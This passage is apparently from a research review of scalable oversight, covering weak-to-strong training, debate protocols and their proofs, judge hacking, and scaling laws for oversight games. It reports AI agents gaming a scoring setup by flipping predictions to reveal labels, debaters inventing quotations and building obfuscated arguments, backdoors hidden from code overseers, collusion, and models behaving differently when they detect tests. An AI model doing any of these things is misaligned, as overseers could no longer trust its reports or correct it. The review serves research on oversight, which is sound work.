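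The capability gap was also small. The researchers decided against using GPT-2-level supervisors because they are too weak to work with a strong model's arguments. This limits what debate can add after a jump in capability, since the supervisor must understand the debate to produce better labels. It is not yet known whether combining debate with weak-to-strong training would help across a wide gap.

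### A transfer test, from small models to Claude

Some recent methods recover nearly the whole gap. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses a teacher's internal activity to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. Students trained this way did as well as students trained on correct answers, and sometimes better, in general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. But training the predictor presumably requires some questions whose correct answers are already known.

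High scores on the models used to develop a method do not show that it will work on others. The most direct evidence on this comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to invent better weak-to-strong methods. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a newer one with 4 billion on the task of choosing the better of two chat responses.

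Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method reached 0.97.

That figure is probably too optimistic. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and see each score, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. One trick was to change a single prediction and check whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

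The transfer results are more informative:

- The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not the method itself.
- The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code.
- A third method, with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points when the researchers tried it with Anthropic's production systems. That was within the noise.

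Anthropic's shorter account calls the method tried on Sonnet 4 the most effective, but the technical account identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. Neither account reports a production-model test of the method that scored 0.97.

Assumption 6 explains the failure on code fairly well. The second-best method relied heavily on the answers the student would give without any training, which were much worse on code than on mathematics. The method worked with the same student on mathematics, where the student already had the knowledge it lacked on code.

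The Sonnet 4 result is harder to interpret. The method uses several differently worded prompts to find which response the untrained student prefers. It then estimates where the supervisor's labels are unreliable and relies more on the student's preferences there. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect "an elicitation failure on our part", meaning that the model had the knowledge but they failed to elicit it. They had asked for only an A or B answer, without letting the model reason first.

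An earlier experiment supports their explanation. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label pairs of responses without human labels. An assistant trained on those labels scored about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The base model therefore seems to have contained a usable concept of a good response, although another Claude model scored the assistants.

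Even so, an elicitation failure matters to a developer who relies on the method. The researchers could see that the gain was negligible because they had a reliable test set. On work that nobody can check, the developer would not know that the method had stopped working, or why. Failures on small models may not carry over to more capable ones either. The agents' ideas that used reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed with the small Qwen models, but the researchers think they might work with more capable models.

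### Questions that no person has answered

For most of the tasks above, people had already written right or nearly right answers. But a superhuman model might have to judge whether a new chip design has a flaw that no engineer would recognise. It could not have learned the answer from human text, and its human supervisors would tend to make the same mistakes as one another.

The most hopeful evidence comes from a task that people do poorly. Wen, Ankner and colleagues asked a Llama model which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, was more likely to be by the man. Human annotators were right 60% of the time. The researchers' method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It reached 80% accuracy without any human labels, about the same as training on the correct answers. The model had evidently learned a pattern that most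 people do not notice.

The same method did no better than guessing when the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. The model could identify which poems mentioned the sun, but the method gave it no indication that the preference depended on this. Weak labels could have supplied that information, an advantage of weak-to-strong training over methods with no labels.

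Correct labels for easy questions are not always enough to bring out a model's skill on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on harder ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. A human supervisor who labels only the cases people understand could face the same limit.

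The student may also settle on a different concept that fits the labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels only for easier questions. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods were also about as confident on political questions with no factual answer as on mathematics.

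Canavan and colleagues note that the confidence losses used in weak-to-strong training resemble techniques they tested, though they did not test weak-to-strong training itself. In a superhuman model, the concept competing with the truth could be "what a human expert would believe". That concept would match human labels better than the truth does, because it would also predict the experts' mistakes. A confidence loss could then strengthen it instead of the truth.

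Burns and colleagues list further assumptions behind any practical use of their method, including that base models have no long-term goals that would lead them to deceive their trainers. They also assume that the first models able to automate alignment research will be only moderately superhuman, with a gap of perhaps four orders of magnitude of effective compute to bridge. A gap of that size is well within the range of their experiments. But compute does not measure whether a model can imitate its supervisors, so a smaller gap between a model and its human supervisors could still be harder to bridge than a larger one between two models.

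The claim that a strong model can outperform its weak supervisor will still hold for a new model if that model clearly represents the concept being taught and cannot easily predict the supervisor's errors. A developer can check the first condition on similar questions with known answers. Checking the second requires human labels, because small models make different mistakes than humans do.

A particular score, such as recovering 80% or 97% of the gap, is unlikely to survive a jump in capability, because scores already vary sharply between tasks and models. Even a high score may not be good enough. If supervisors are right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 98%, recovering 80% of the gap gives 90.4% accuracy, and the remaining errors will probably be concentrated where the supervisors are consistently wrong.

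No one yet knows whether training on weak labels would lead a strong model to give correct answers to questions that no person has answered. Researchers could test this with questions whose answers became known only after a model's pretraining ended, such as the results of new laboratory experiments. People who find the questions difficult would supply the labels, and researchers would train successive generations of models on them. They should also test each model without this training to see whether the labels helped.

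## What the theory of debate guarantees, and whether strong models meet its conditions

Proofs about debate cover any debaters and any judge that meet certain conditions, so they remain valid when models improve, whereas experiments describe the models tested. A capability jump can still change whether real models and judges meet those conditions. It is most likely to affect assumption 3, that truth is easier to defend than falsehood, and assumption 7, that a model tries as hard and acts the same in tests as in use.

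### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. They show mathematically how, if the claim holds, a limited judge could settle questions far too hard for the judge to answer alone.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 1 to 16, when there are really 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob then picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they repeat this until a single number remains.

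| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Half that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 in 9–10, 1 in 11–12 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 9 is prime, 10 is not | 9 |

The judge adds up Alice's figures at each step and checks one number at the end. Since 9 is 3 × 3, Alice loses. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, so she cannot hide the error by dividing the range differently. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. A range of 16 numbers takes four divisions, and a range of a billion takes only 30.

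Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both sides play optimally, a judge with moderate computing time can settle any question in the complexity class PSPACE. This class contains the questions a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation took exponentially long. A judge who just checks a single model's answer can settle only questions whose solutions are easy to verify once found. Irving and colleagues call the comparison to complexity classes an analogy and do not expect trained models to reach all of PSPACE.

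They also ran a small experiment with debaters that played close to their best. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and a judge program saw only the six pixels they revealed. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% after a debate. The dishonest side had to name its digit in advance, and without that rule, accuracy after a debate was only 74.4%.

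When a lying debater won, it had usually claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where the 8 would have a line. Even with nearly perfect play, the honest debater's advantage depended on the details of the rules.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob has to know which half contains the lie. He can count the primes up to 16, but neither debater could count the primes among all 300-digit numbers one by one. The 2018 proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

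*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes experiments in which people with ordinary abilities debated physics problems under similar rules. The researchers had already found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater exploited an ambiguous word, the opponent could question a copy of the debater who did not know how the debate had continued. But a dishonest debater could still often build what the researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

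Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime and offers two supporting claims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X other than itself. The honest debater can show with a standard test that the number is not prime, so at least one of the supporting claims must be false. But to say which one, the honest debater would need to know where the factors lie, and the cryptographers chose the number so that its factors would be extremely hard to find.

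The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest side's proof contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But in the physics debates, they could not find a reliable difference between honest arguments and obfuscated ones.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to examine 20 steps at random. The chance of finding the error is 2%. In the other 98% of cases, every step the judge examines is correct, as it would be in a sound argument. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the judge also often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small step to favour the honest side.

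They concluded that debate can support an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought that many important decisions have no such argument.

Greater capability does not clearly help models meet the theory's conditions, because a stronger honest debater can search more steps of an argument but a stronger dishonest one can make the argument longer. A model may also reach an answer through pattern recognition, as an experienced doctor recognises a disease. It would then have to justify the answer with a long chain of simple steps that does not resemble how it reached the answer, and it might miss an error in that chain. This mismatch will probably grow as models learn concepts that people lack.

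In the training experiments described earlier, critics relied on cruder tricks than obfuscation, such as inventing quotations. A model that can win with those tricks doesn't need to obfuscate, so the absence of obfuscation from current experiments is only weak evidence that it will be absent from later ones.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The first reply to this problem, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, has one debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater can check each step and point to a faulty one, and human judges assess only that step.

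"Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest side can win with a moderate amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument. In the paper's example, a model drafts a long legal contract, and human raters see only a small, fixed number of sentences. The researchers also used a computer to check the proof of the main theorem for judges whose answers vary.

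A fixed number of judgements can still be enormous. As Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set out the protocol, the number of samples needed to settle one disputed step is:

Samples = 192 × d² × log 100, where d is 150K rounded up

K measures how sensitive the final answer is to human judgement. If K is 1, changing the probability of every human answer by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point. Even then, d is 150 and the formula requires about 20 million judgements. Doubling K quadruples that number. Mathematicians rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer judgements, but the proof alone does not show that a developer could afford the procedure.

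The requirement to write out the whole argument is harder to avoid. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can judge may be too long for a model to produce, even when a version another AI can judge is short. For a change to a large program, the debater would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. If stronger models take larger steps in their own reasoning, they will have to fill in more for human readers, and fewer of their answers will meet this requirement.

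### Prover-estimator debate

The second reply keeps the original idea of examining only part of an argument, but changes who has to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller claims, and the estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

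In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each of Alice's two claims a probability of 50%. To beat him, Alice must know which estimate is too low. If she doesn't know where the factors are either, she can only guess, which gains her nothing on average, so an error that neither side can locate now counts against the person who made the argument.

The researchers proved that an honest Alice with a suitable argument wins against any Bob. They also proved that an honest Bob, using computing effort comparable to Alice's, wins on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated. The second proof constructs Bob after fixing Alice's strategy, so in training Bob has to keep up with Alice as she changes.

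A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims do not change its conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any step is false. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being true, the whole argument has about a 90% chance of holding. If Bob lowers each estimate to 99%, that chance falls to 37%. Nobody can judge ordinary claims precisely enough to tell 99% from 99.9%, so Bob can defeat the argument even if it is correct. An argument that holds when at least 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence are true would easily survive the same change.

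When a claim has no stable argument, the protocol rejects it, so the stability condition limits usefulness more than safety, as long as the developer accepts the rejection. After a capability jump, the protocol might reject many correct and valuable answers, and the developer might be tempted to use them anyway. Nobody has measured what share of real questions have stable arguments.

Theory also calls for some caution, because a proof that does not go out of date can still be wrong. An earlier version of this paper defined stability incorrectly, and its main theorem was wrong. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 version contains the new proof.

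### How little the judge has to read

The third result concerns the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a calculation made up of simple logical operations, called gates, they proved that:

Bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

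Alice writes down the result of every gate, and Bob gives the position of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, then the gate's result and its two inputs. For a circuit with a million gates, the position takes about 20 bits, so the judge reads about 23 bits in total. For a billion gates, the total is about 33. There is little room to reduce these totals, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits to answer any question that depends on all n bits of its input.

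The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. It does not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, because Bob must still find the faulty gate. The measure also counts how much material the judge reads but ignores how hard that material is to assess. Checking one logical operation is trivial, but deciding whether one sentence in a contract is fair may take an expert an hour.

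| Protocol | What the proof shows | Main condition | Likely effect of a capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | A limited judge can settle very hard questions | Both debaters play perfectly | Play improves, but so does obfuscation |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | The honest side wins with moderate effort | Someone can write out the whole argument in steps people can check | Harder to meet if models reason in larger steps |
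| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Obfuscated arguments lose on average | The prover can find a stable argument | Unknown, and failure mainly costs useful answers |
| Debate query complexity (2026) | The judge needs to read very little | Perfect debaters and an error-free judge | Saves reading time but does not help find flaws |

### Predictable mistakes by the judge

A judge who is nearly always right can still reach the wrong verdict in every debate if a debater knows where the judge is wrong. Suppose the judge in a prime-counting debate wrongly believes that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13), but is right about every other number from 1 to 128, which is more than 99% of them. The range contains 31 primes. Alice claims 32, and her counts are correct for every part of the range except those that contain 91, where they are one too high. Bob honestly disputes the wrong counts until the only question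 left is whether 91 is prime, and the judge rules for Alice every time.

If the judge instead made random mistakes on 1% of checks, Alice would win about 1% of the time. Buhl and colleagues likewise expect random errors to average out during training and worry about systematic ones. A fixed judge becomes less reliable as debaters become more capable, because they get better at finding its systematic errors.

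*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Adding judges would not help if they shared the same error, such as believing that 91 is prime.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury in that study. When people's votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, though the low starting point may exaggerate the gain, as with the individual judges. No jury design significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, and increasing the panel from three members to seven did not reliably help.

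Discussion among copies of the same model could move judges away from the right answer. In three-member panels, a judge who alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. In diverse panels the figures were 18.7% and 25.8%, respectively. The pattern was statistically clear only with seven judges. The diverse panels varied both the models and the people they imitated, so it is unclear which helped. The debaters argued for assigned statements, so they could not search for the jury's weakest point, and that search is what matters most for judge hacking.

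Two other papers from 2026 support the doubts about AI juries. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement (2026)* reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries of Qwen3 models. Nine such judges provide barely more than one effective vote, by the formula given earlier. Correlations were lower for stronger MiniMax models, at 0.66 to 0.71. Juries that mixed model families still did worse than independent judges would have. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)*, a jury of three language models repeated another AI judge's confident errors in 82 of 83 cases, though mistakes in the answer key could account for some of those cases.

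Another approach is for the judge to choose checks at random after the model has committed to its claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves a guarantee for this approach that allows for human mistakes and a model with unlimited computing power. One example is checking the product of two large tables of numbers. A known random test catches a wrong product at least half the time. If a person carries out each test correctly 98% of the time, a wrong product has at most about a 4% chance of passing five tests, while a correct one has at least a 90% chance. With ten tests, the figures are about 0.1% and 82%, so extra tests catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

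A capability jump does not weaken this guarantee, because a more capable model still can't predict a random choice. But the user must know how often each check would miss a false claim. These rates are known for some calculations and for schedules with a fixed list of requirements, but not for judging a research plan.

Even when the verdict is correct, a debater can influence what else the judge comes to believe. Holland and colleagues studied debaters that win honestly but use their remaining freedom to do this. For example, a debate about whether a bridge design is safe could consist entirely of true statements chosen to make one supplier look bad. In their mathematical model, a debater can hide only a little information in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose having the opponent look for persistent small deviations, which limits this strategy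 but not every form of hidden influence.

### What developers would have to show

The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues turns the theory into a list of what a developer would need to establish. They base it on prover-estimator debate and wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet make a strong version of the argument. The argument depends mainly on four conditions.

**Training must converge.** The theory describes an equilibrium, in which neither debater can do better by changing its behaviour. Training might instead stop at a point where small changes no longer help but a very different strategy would. Rewards level off in both cases, so a developer can't distinguish them by that sign alone. The mathematical support for convergence comes from much simpler games, and Buhl and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about whether ordinary training finds the equilibrium in a realistic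 time.

**Models must explore fully.** This condition fails if a model avoids a strategy, such as a powerful counterargument, so that training cannot reinforce it. One proposed check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back much. Buhl and colleagues like this approach because a developer doesn't have to define or detect scheming, only show that the model is not giving up substantial reward. However, the check is only reliable if the judge assigns rewards accurately.

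**The participants must not collude.** Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, two debaters that care only about reward have no reason to cooperate. Irving and colleagues add that remembering earlier debates does not change the best strategy in such a game. This argument fails if the debaters are copies of one model that values something more than winning, since both could avoid a subject with little effect on either's chance of winning. Buhl and colleagues focus on the risk that the judge colludes with the system in training. People cannot judge every training debate, so a model has to imitate human judges, and it could misrepresent the judges' views to help that system.

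**Judge errors must stay within known limits.** The developer has to limit both the systematic errors that people make and those that imitating people adds. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the argument, and they do not know how low the error rate must be. They suggest choosing suitable judges, giving them better tools and preventing debaters from making types of claims that people reliably misjudge. Prover-estimator debate has a further weakness, because a debater could use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice.

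If any one of these conditions fails, the theorem may no longer apply to the model's behaviour. Judge errors caused this in Kenton and colleagues' training experiment, where a critic facing a weakened judge learned to win by inventing claims.

Even if all four conditions hold, the argument applies only where a few errors do little harm before the next round of training corrects them. If each decision can cause at most $50 of damage and the developer updates the model after every 200 decisions, the damage between updates is at most $10,000. If one decision can destroy a company's data, even frequent updates may come too late to prevent the loss. Buhl and colleagues describe a setting in which an AI research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, and developers regularly reset it. More capable agents are useful largely because companies can trust them with wider access and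 longer tasks, so commercial pressure works against keeping the harm from errors small.

### Whether current models act alike in tests and in use

The proofs apply to debaters that try to win each debate. A model that can distinguish training from deployment could behave differently in each, and theorems about the training game would not cover its behaviour in deployment. Continuing to train during deployment removes much of the difference between the two, because any answer could then be debated. Where developers cannot do that, they need direct evidence that the model behaves the same way in deployment as in training.

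Such evidence is becoming harder to obtain. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 expert interviews to identify ways oversight could deteriorate. In a personal comment on that work, Taylor judged that people could usually catch deliberate misbehaviour by current models. But he thought today's conditions were unusually easy, and listed situational awareness among the main reasons they might not last. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, including whether somebody is testing it.

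The Institute then tracked the properties that make models monitorable, meaning that people or other AI systems can catch them doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening in the leading models they tested before release, some faster than they had expected. They also mentioned recent incidents in which AI agents did not behave as intended, including one during the Institute's own testing.

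These findings concern the monitoring of AI agents, and they do not show that any model has argued differently in a debate because it recognised a test. But they weaken the case for assuming that models would not do so. To find out whether a model is exploring fully, or whether two copies are avoiding the same subject, a developer has to rely partly on the model's actions and its written reasoning, though that reasoning may not be faithful. If the actions and reasoning become less informative, the developer may be unable to tell whether a model meets the conditions or only appears to.

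A model that suspects it is being tested can make debate look safer than it is. If it is more honest than usual, truth will appear to have a larger advantage than it has in real use. If it hides its abilities, a developer will underestimate how persuasive it can be. Findings about what a judge can check are less affected, as long as the arguments in the test are as strong as those the judge will face later.

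The theorems survive any capability jump. So does the advice to let the judge choose checks at random, for tasks where the user knows how often a check would miss a false claim. We don't yet know whether honesty will be the winning strategy for strong models trained with debate, because that depends on conditions nobody has shown they meet. Obfuscated arguments are the easiest part to test. Researchers could give debaters sound arguments and otherwise similar ones with a single planted error, hide the error's location from both sides, and measure how often the judge can tell the sound arguments from the flawed ones as they get longer. Repeating this with each new generation of models, under both the original rules and prover-estimator debate, would show whether the honest side's ability to find flaws is keeping pace with the other side's ability to hide them.

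## How to forecast the next generation's result and test the forecast

A list of assumptions shows what could break a result. To estimate the size of an effect with the next model, a forecaster also needs measurements at several capability gaps and a rule for extrapolating from them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers such a rule, treating oversight as a game and rating the players as in chess.

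### Ratings for judges and opponents

In each game, an opponent tries to get something past an overseer. In a debate, the overseer is the judge. Engels and colleagues had language models play both roles and gave each model two Elo ratings, one as overseer and one as opponent. If E_G is the overseer's rating and E_H is the opponent's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

Chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) / 400))

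An overseer's win rate depends only on the difference between its rating and its opponent's. It wins 50% of games when the ratings are equal, 64% when it leads by 100 points and 91% when it leads by 400.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To forecast how a new model will play, Engels and colleagues relate game skill to general ability, which they measure with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They assume that skill plotted against general ability forms a straight line between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a model can't play the game, and small improvements in general ability make no difference. Beyond it, skill rises steadily until the model plays as well as the game allows.

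They first tried this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 can always win, because any reply leaves 21 within reach. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' ratings showed both plateaus and a rise between them, with some irregularities among the weaker models. The upper plateau began once the models had found the winning strategy.

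### A worked example with a fixed judge

Suppose a developer keeps one older model as the judge. The current opponent scores 400 points above the judge in general ability, but its rating in the oversight game is 100 points below the judge's, so it loses 64% of the time. The next opponent will be 800 points above the judge in general ability. The forecast depends on how much the extra 400 points raise the opponent's rating in the oversight game.

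| Opponent's game rating as its general score rises by 400 | Judge's lead at a gap of 800 | Judge wins |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100 | 64% |
| Rises by one point for every two | −100 | 36% |
| Rises point for point, but levels off after 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Rises point for point | −300 | 15% |

In the last row, the opponent gains 400 points and moves from 100 behind to 300 ahead, so the judge's chance is 1 / (1 + 10^0.75), or 15%. All four rows have the same result at a gap of 400, so a forecaster can't choose between them using a paper that reports only one gap.

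If the judge also improves, the forecast depends on the slope of the judge's line too. In Mafia, one of the games Engels and colleagues used, five villagers try to identify one secret killer by discussion and vote. More capable models were better in both roles, but the villagers' line was steeper, so the villagers' chances would improve with each generation if the killer stayed ahead of them by the same margin in general capability.

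The slopes were reversed in a game where the opponent hid a backdoor (a secret malfunction) in a program and the overseer inspected the code. Greater general ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. The more capable opponents did better only because they were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, not because they hid it better. This gain will run out once almost every backdoor works, so the slope measured on current models could overstate the next opponent's improvement. Forecasters should split a score into its parts, where they can, before extrapolating it.

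### Why the debaters' line is flat

Debate had the most encouraging trend. On questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters did no better at misleading a given judge. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern with hidden stories and logic problems, but on a set of yes-or-no reading questions, performance in both roles stayed mostly flat as capability increased. They suggest that a specialised judge might remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

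The flat line partly follows from the format, as they acknowledge. The two debaters are equally capable, so a new model makes both the honest and the dishonest side more skilled. Both could become far more persuasive without changing the judge's accuracy. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a flat line in consultancy, where no opponent responds. It may not hold in debates about long technical arguments either, if extra skill helps the dishonest debater hide an error more than it helps the honest debater find it.

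A flat line can also be the lower plateau. If none of the tested models can build an argument with an error that nobody can locate, their scores will show no effect of that skill, but the next model might have it. The earlier models' scores would look the same whether the line was going to stay flat or was about to rise.

The predicted success rate matters as much as the slope. Engels and colleagues used their fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 general points above the first overseer, allowing for intermediate overseers where those helped. The rates were 51.7% for Debate and 13.5% for Mafia, and each should be compared with chance. Villagers who play at random almost never win, but a debate judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time. Debate's advantage of 1.7 points over guessing is too small to use, so a finding with that forecast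 would not survive the jump.

The 15% in the worked example also needs careful interpretation if the game is a debate between two answers. A judge who couldn't follow the debaters would score about 50% by guessing. A score of 15% would mean that the debaters could reliably lead the judge to the wrong answer, which is a much stronger claim.

### Chains of overseers

A developer might avoid a wide capability gap by moving in smaller steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

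Suppose the judge's skill and the opponent's skill each rise one point for every point of general ability, and the judge again leads by 100 points at a gap of 400. The target is a model 800 points above the first judge.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 400 | 64% | 41% |
| 4 | 200 | 85% | 52% |
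| 8 | 100 | 91% | 47% |

Four steps are much better than one, but the chain still fails nearly half the time. With eight steps, the added chances of failure outweigh the benefit of the smaller gaps. Engels and colleagues found that a single step was best in games that favour the opponent even when both sides are equally capable.

Multiplying the chances assumes the steps are independent, and the experiments tested only single steps. If successive judges share blind spots, they will tend to fail on the same cases. The chance that a chain succeeds at every step may then be higher than the product, but the failures will be concentrated where every judge is weak. A developer who checked only typical cases could miss them.

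Engels and colleagues also point out that if a failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of having avoided one shrinks with every round. If each round has a 10% chance of failure, at least one failure within seven rounds is more likely than not.

### How much a fitted line can tell

Even when the straight line is correct, a forecast based on a limited number of games can be very uncertain. Suppose researchers test the fixed judge in 200 games at a gap of 0 and 200 at a gap of 400. The judge should win about 95% of the first set and 64% of the second. Extending the line to a gap of 800 gives a forecast win rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. This interval accounts only for chance variation in the game results.

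A straight-line forecast leaves out the possibility that the trend changes direction or levels off. Accuracy on some simple tasks fell as models grew and then recovered, so a line fitted to the falling part would have wrongly predicted further decline. Engels and colleagues included a plateau in a fit only where the data supported one, but this method cannot detect a plateau that begins beyond the strongest model tested. Their forecasts for the four oversight games assume that skill never levels off.

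The scale for general ability adds more uncertainty. Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect which answers people like, which may have little to do with skill at deceiving an overseer. The choice of scale also affects whether the gap between generations appears to be growing. If each generation gains 100 Elo points and can complete tasks twice as long as the last, the gap is constant in Elo points but grows in hours of work. A forecaster should use the same scale for the old models and the new one, and check whether another reasonable scale gives a very different answer.

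The most important gap in the evidence is that Engels and colleagues did not train their opponents to deceive. They only prompted them to, because many of the models were proprietary and outsiders could not train them. Training against the judge, which led to judge hacking in the experiments described earlier, could raise an opponent's whole line, make it steeper, or both.

### When nobody has the answer key

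Every rating in these games depends on knowing who won, which in a debate requires knowing the correct answer. A forecast for real use therefore relies on assumption 8, that tasks with known answers can stand in for tasks without them.

Oversight results on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them. Researchers usually know an answer because someone could work it out or check it, so these questions are more likely to have arguments that a judge can follow. Models may also have seen the questions in training. And developers can adjust a method until it works on tasks with known answers, but on other tasks they would not notice if it failed. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, attributes the difficulty of overseeing a system smarter than its overseer to this loss of ground truth. In his view, people could still understand what the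 models of late 2025 were doing by reviewing it directly, so experience with those models had not yet tested the hard case.

In a June 2026 podcast interview with Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, gave an example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task. Around 2022, he and his colleagues at DeepMind had a model called Sparrow that mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After they trained it to write poetry as well, it still behaved well on factual questions but would write extremely racist poems. This is one anecdote about an old model, and more capable models may generalise better, as Irving allows. But a similar failure in a research plan might not be as easy to see as a racist poem.

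Researchers can partly test assumption 8 in the same way as weak-to-strong training, using questions whose answers become known only later, such as whether a published finding will replicate. The judge gives a verdict using each oversight method, and the researchers store the verdicts and score them once the answers are known. The model cannot have memorised the answers, and nobody can have tuned the method to them.

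Suppose debate raises accuracy by ten points on questions with an answer key but by only three on questions whose answers arrive later. A forecast based on the answer key would overstate the benefit by a factor of about three. Small samples can hide such a difference. With 200 questions for each method and accuracy near 70%, the margin of error on a difference between two separate groups is about nine points. Using the same questions for both methods should reduce that margin. Judges should also give probabilities, because chance affects many outcomes, so a well-reasoned verdict can turn out wrong.

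Questions with delayed answers, such as how an experiment will turn out, still leave out the hardest cases, those that may never be answered. For example, a company may never find out whether a different ten-year strategy would have been better.

Hubinger recommends another partial substitute, model organisms, which researchers deliberately build with a particular kind of misalignment so that they know what an overseer should find. He expects that the strongest evidence for a future training set-up may have to come from careful tests on these models. But their flaws, like planted bugs, may not be typical of natural ones.

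### What one step up in size can show

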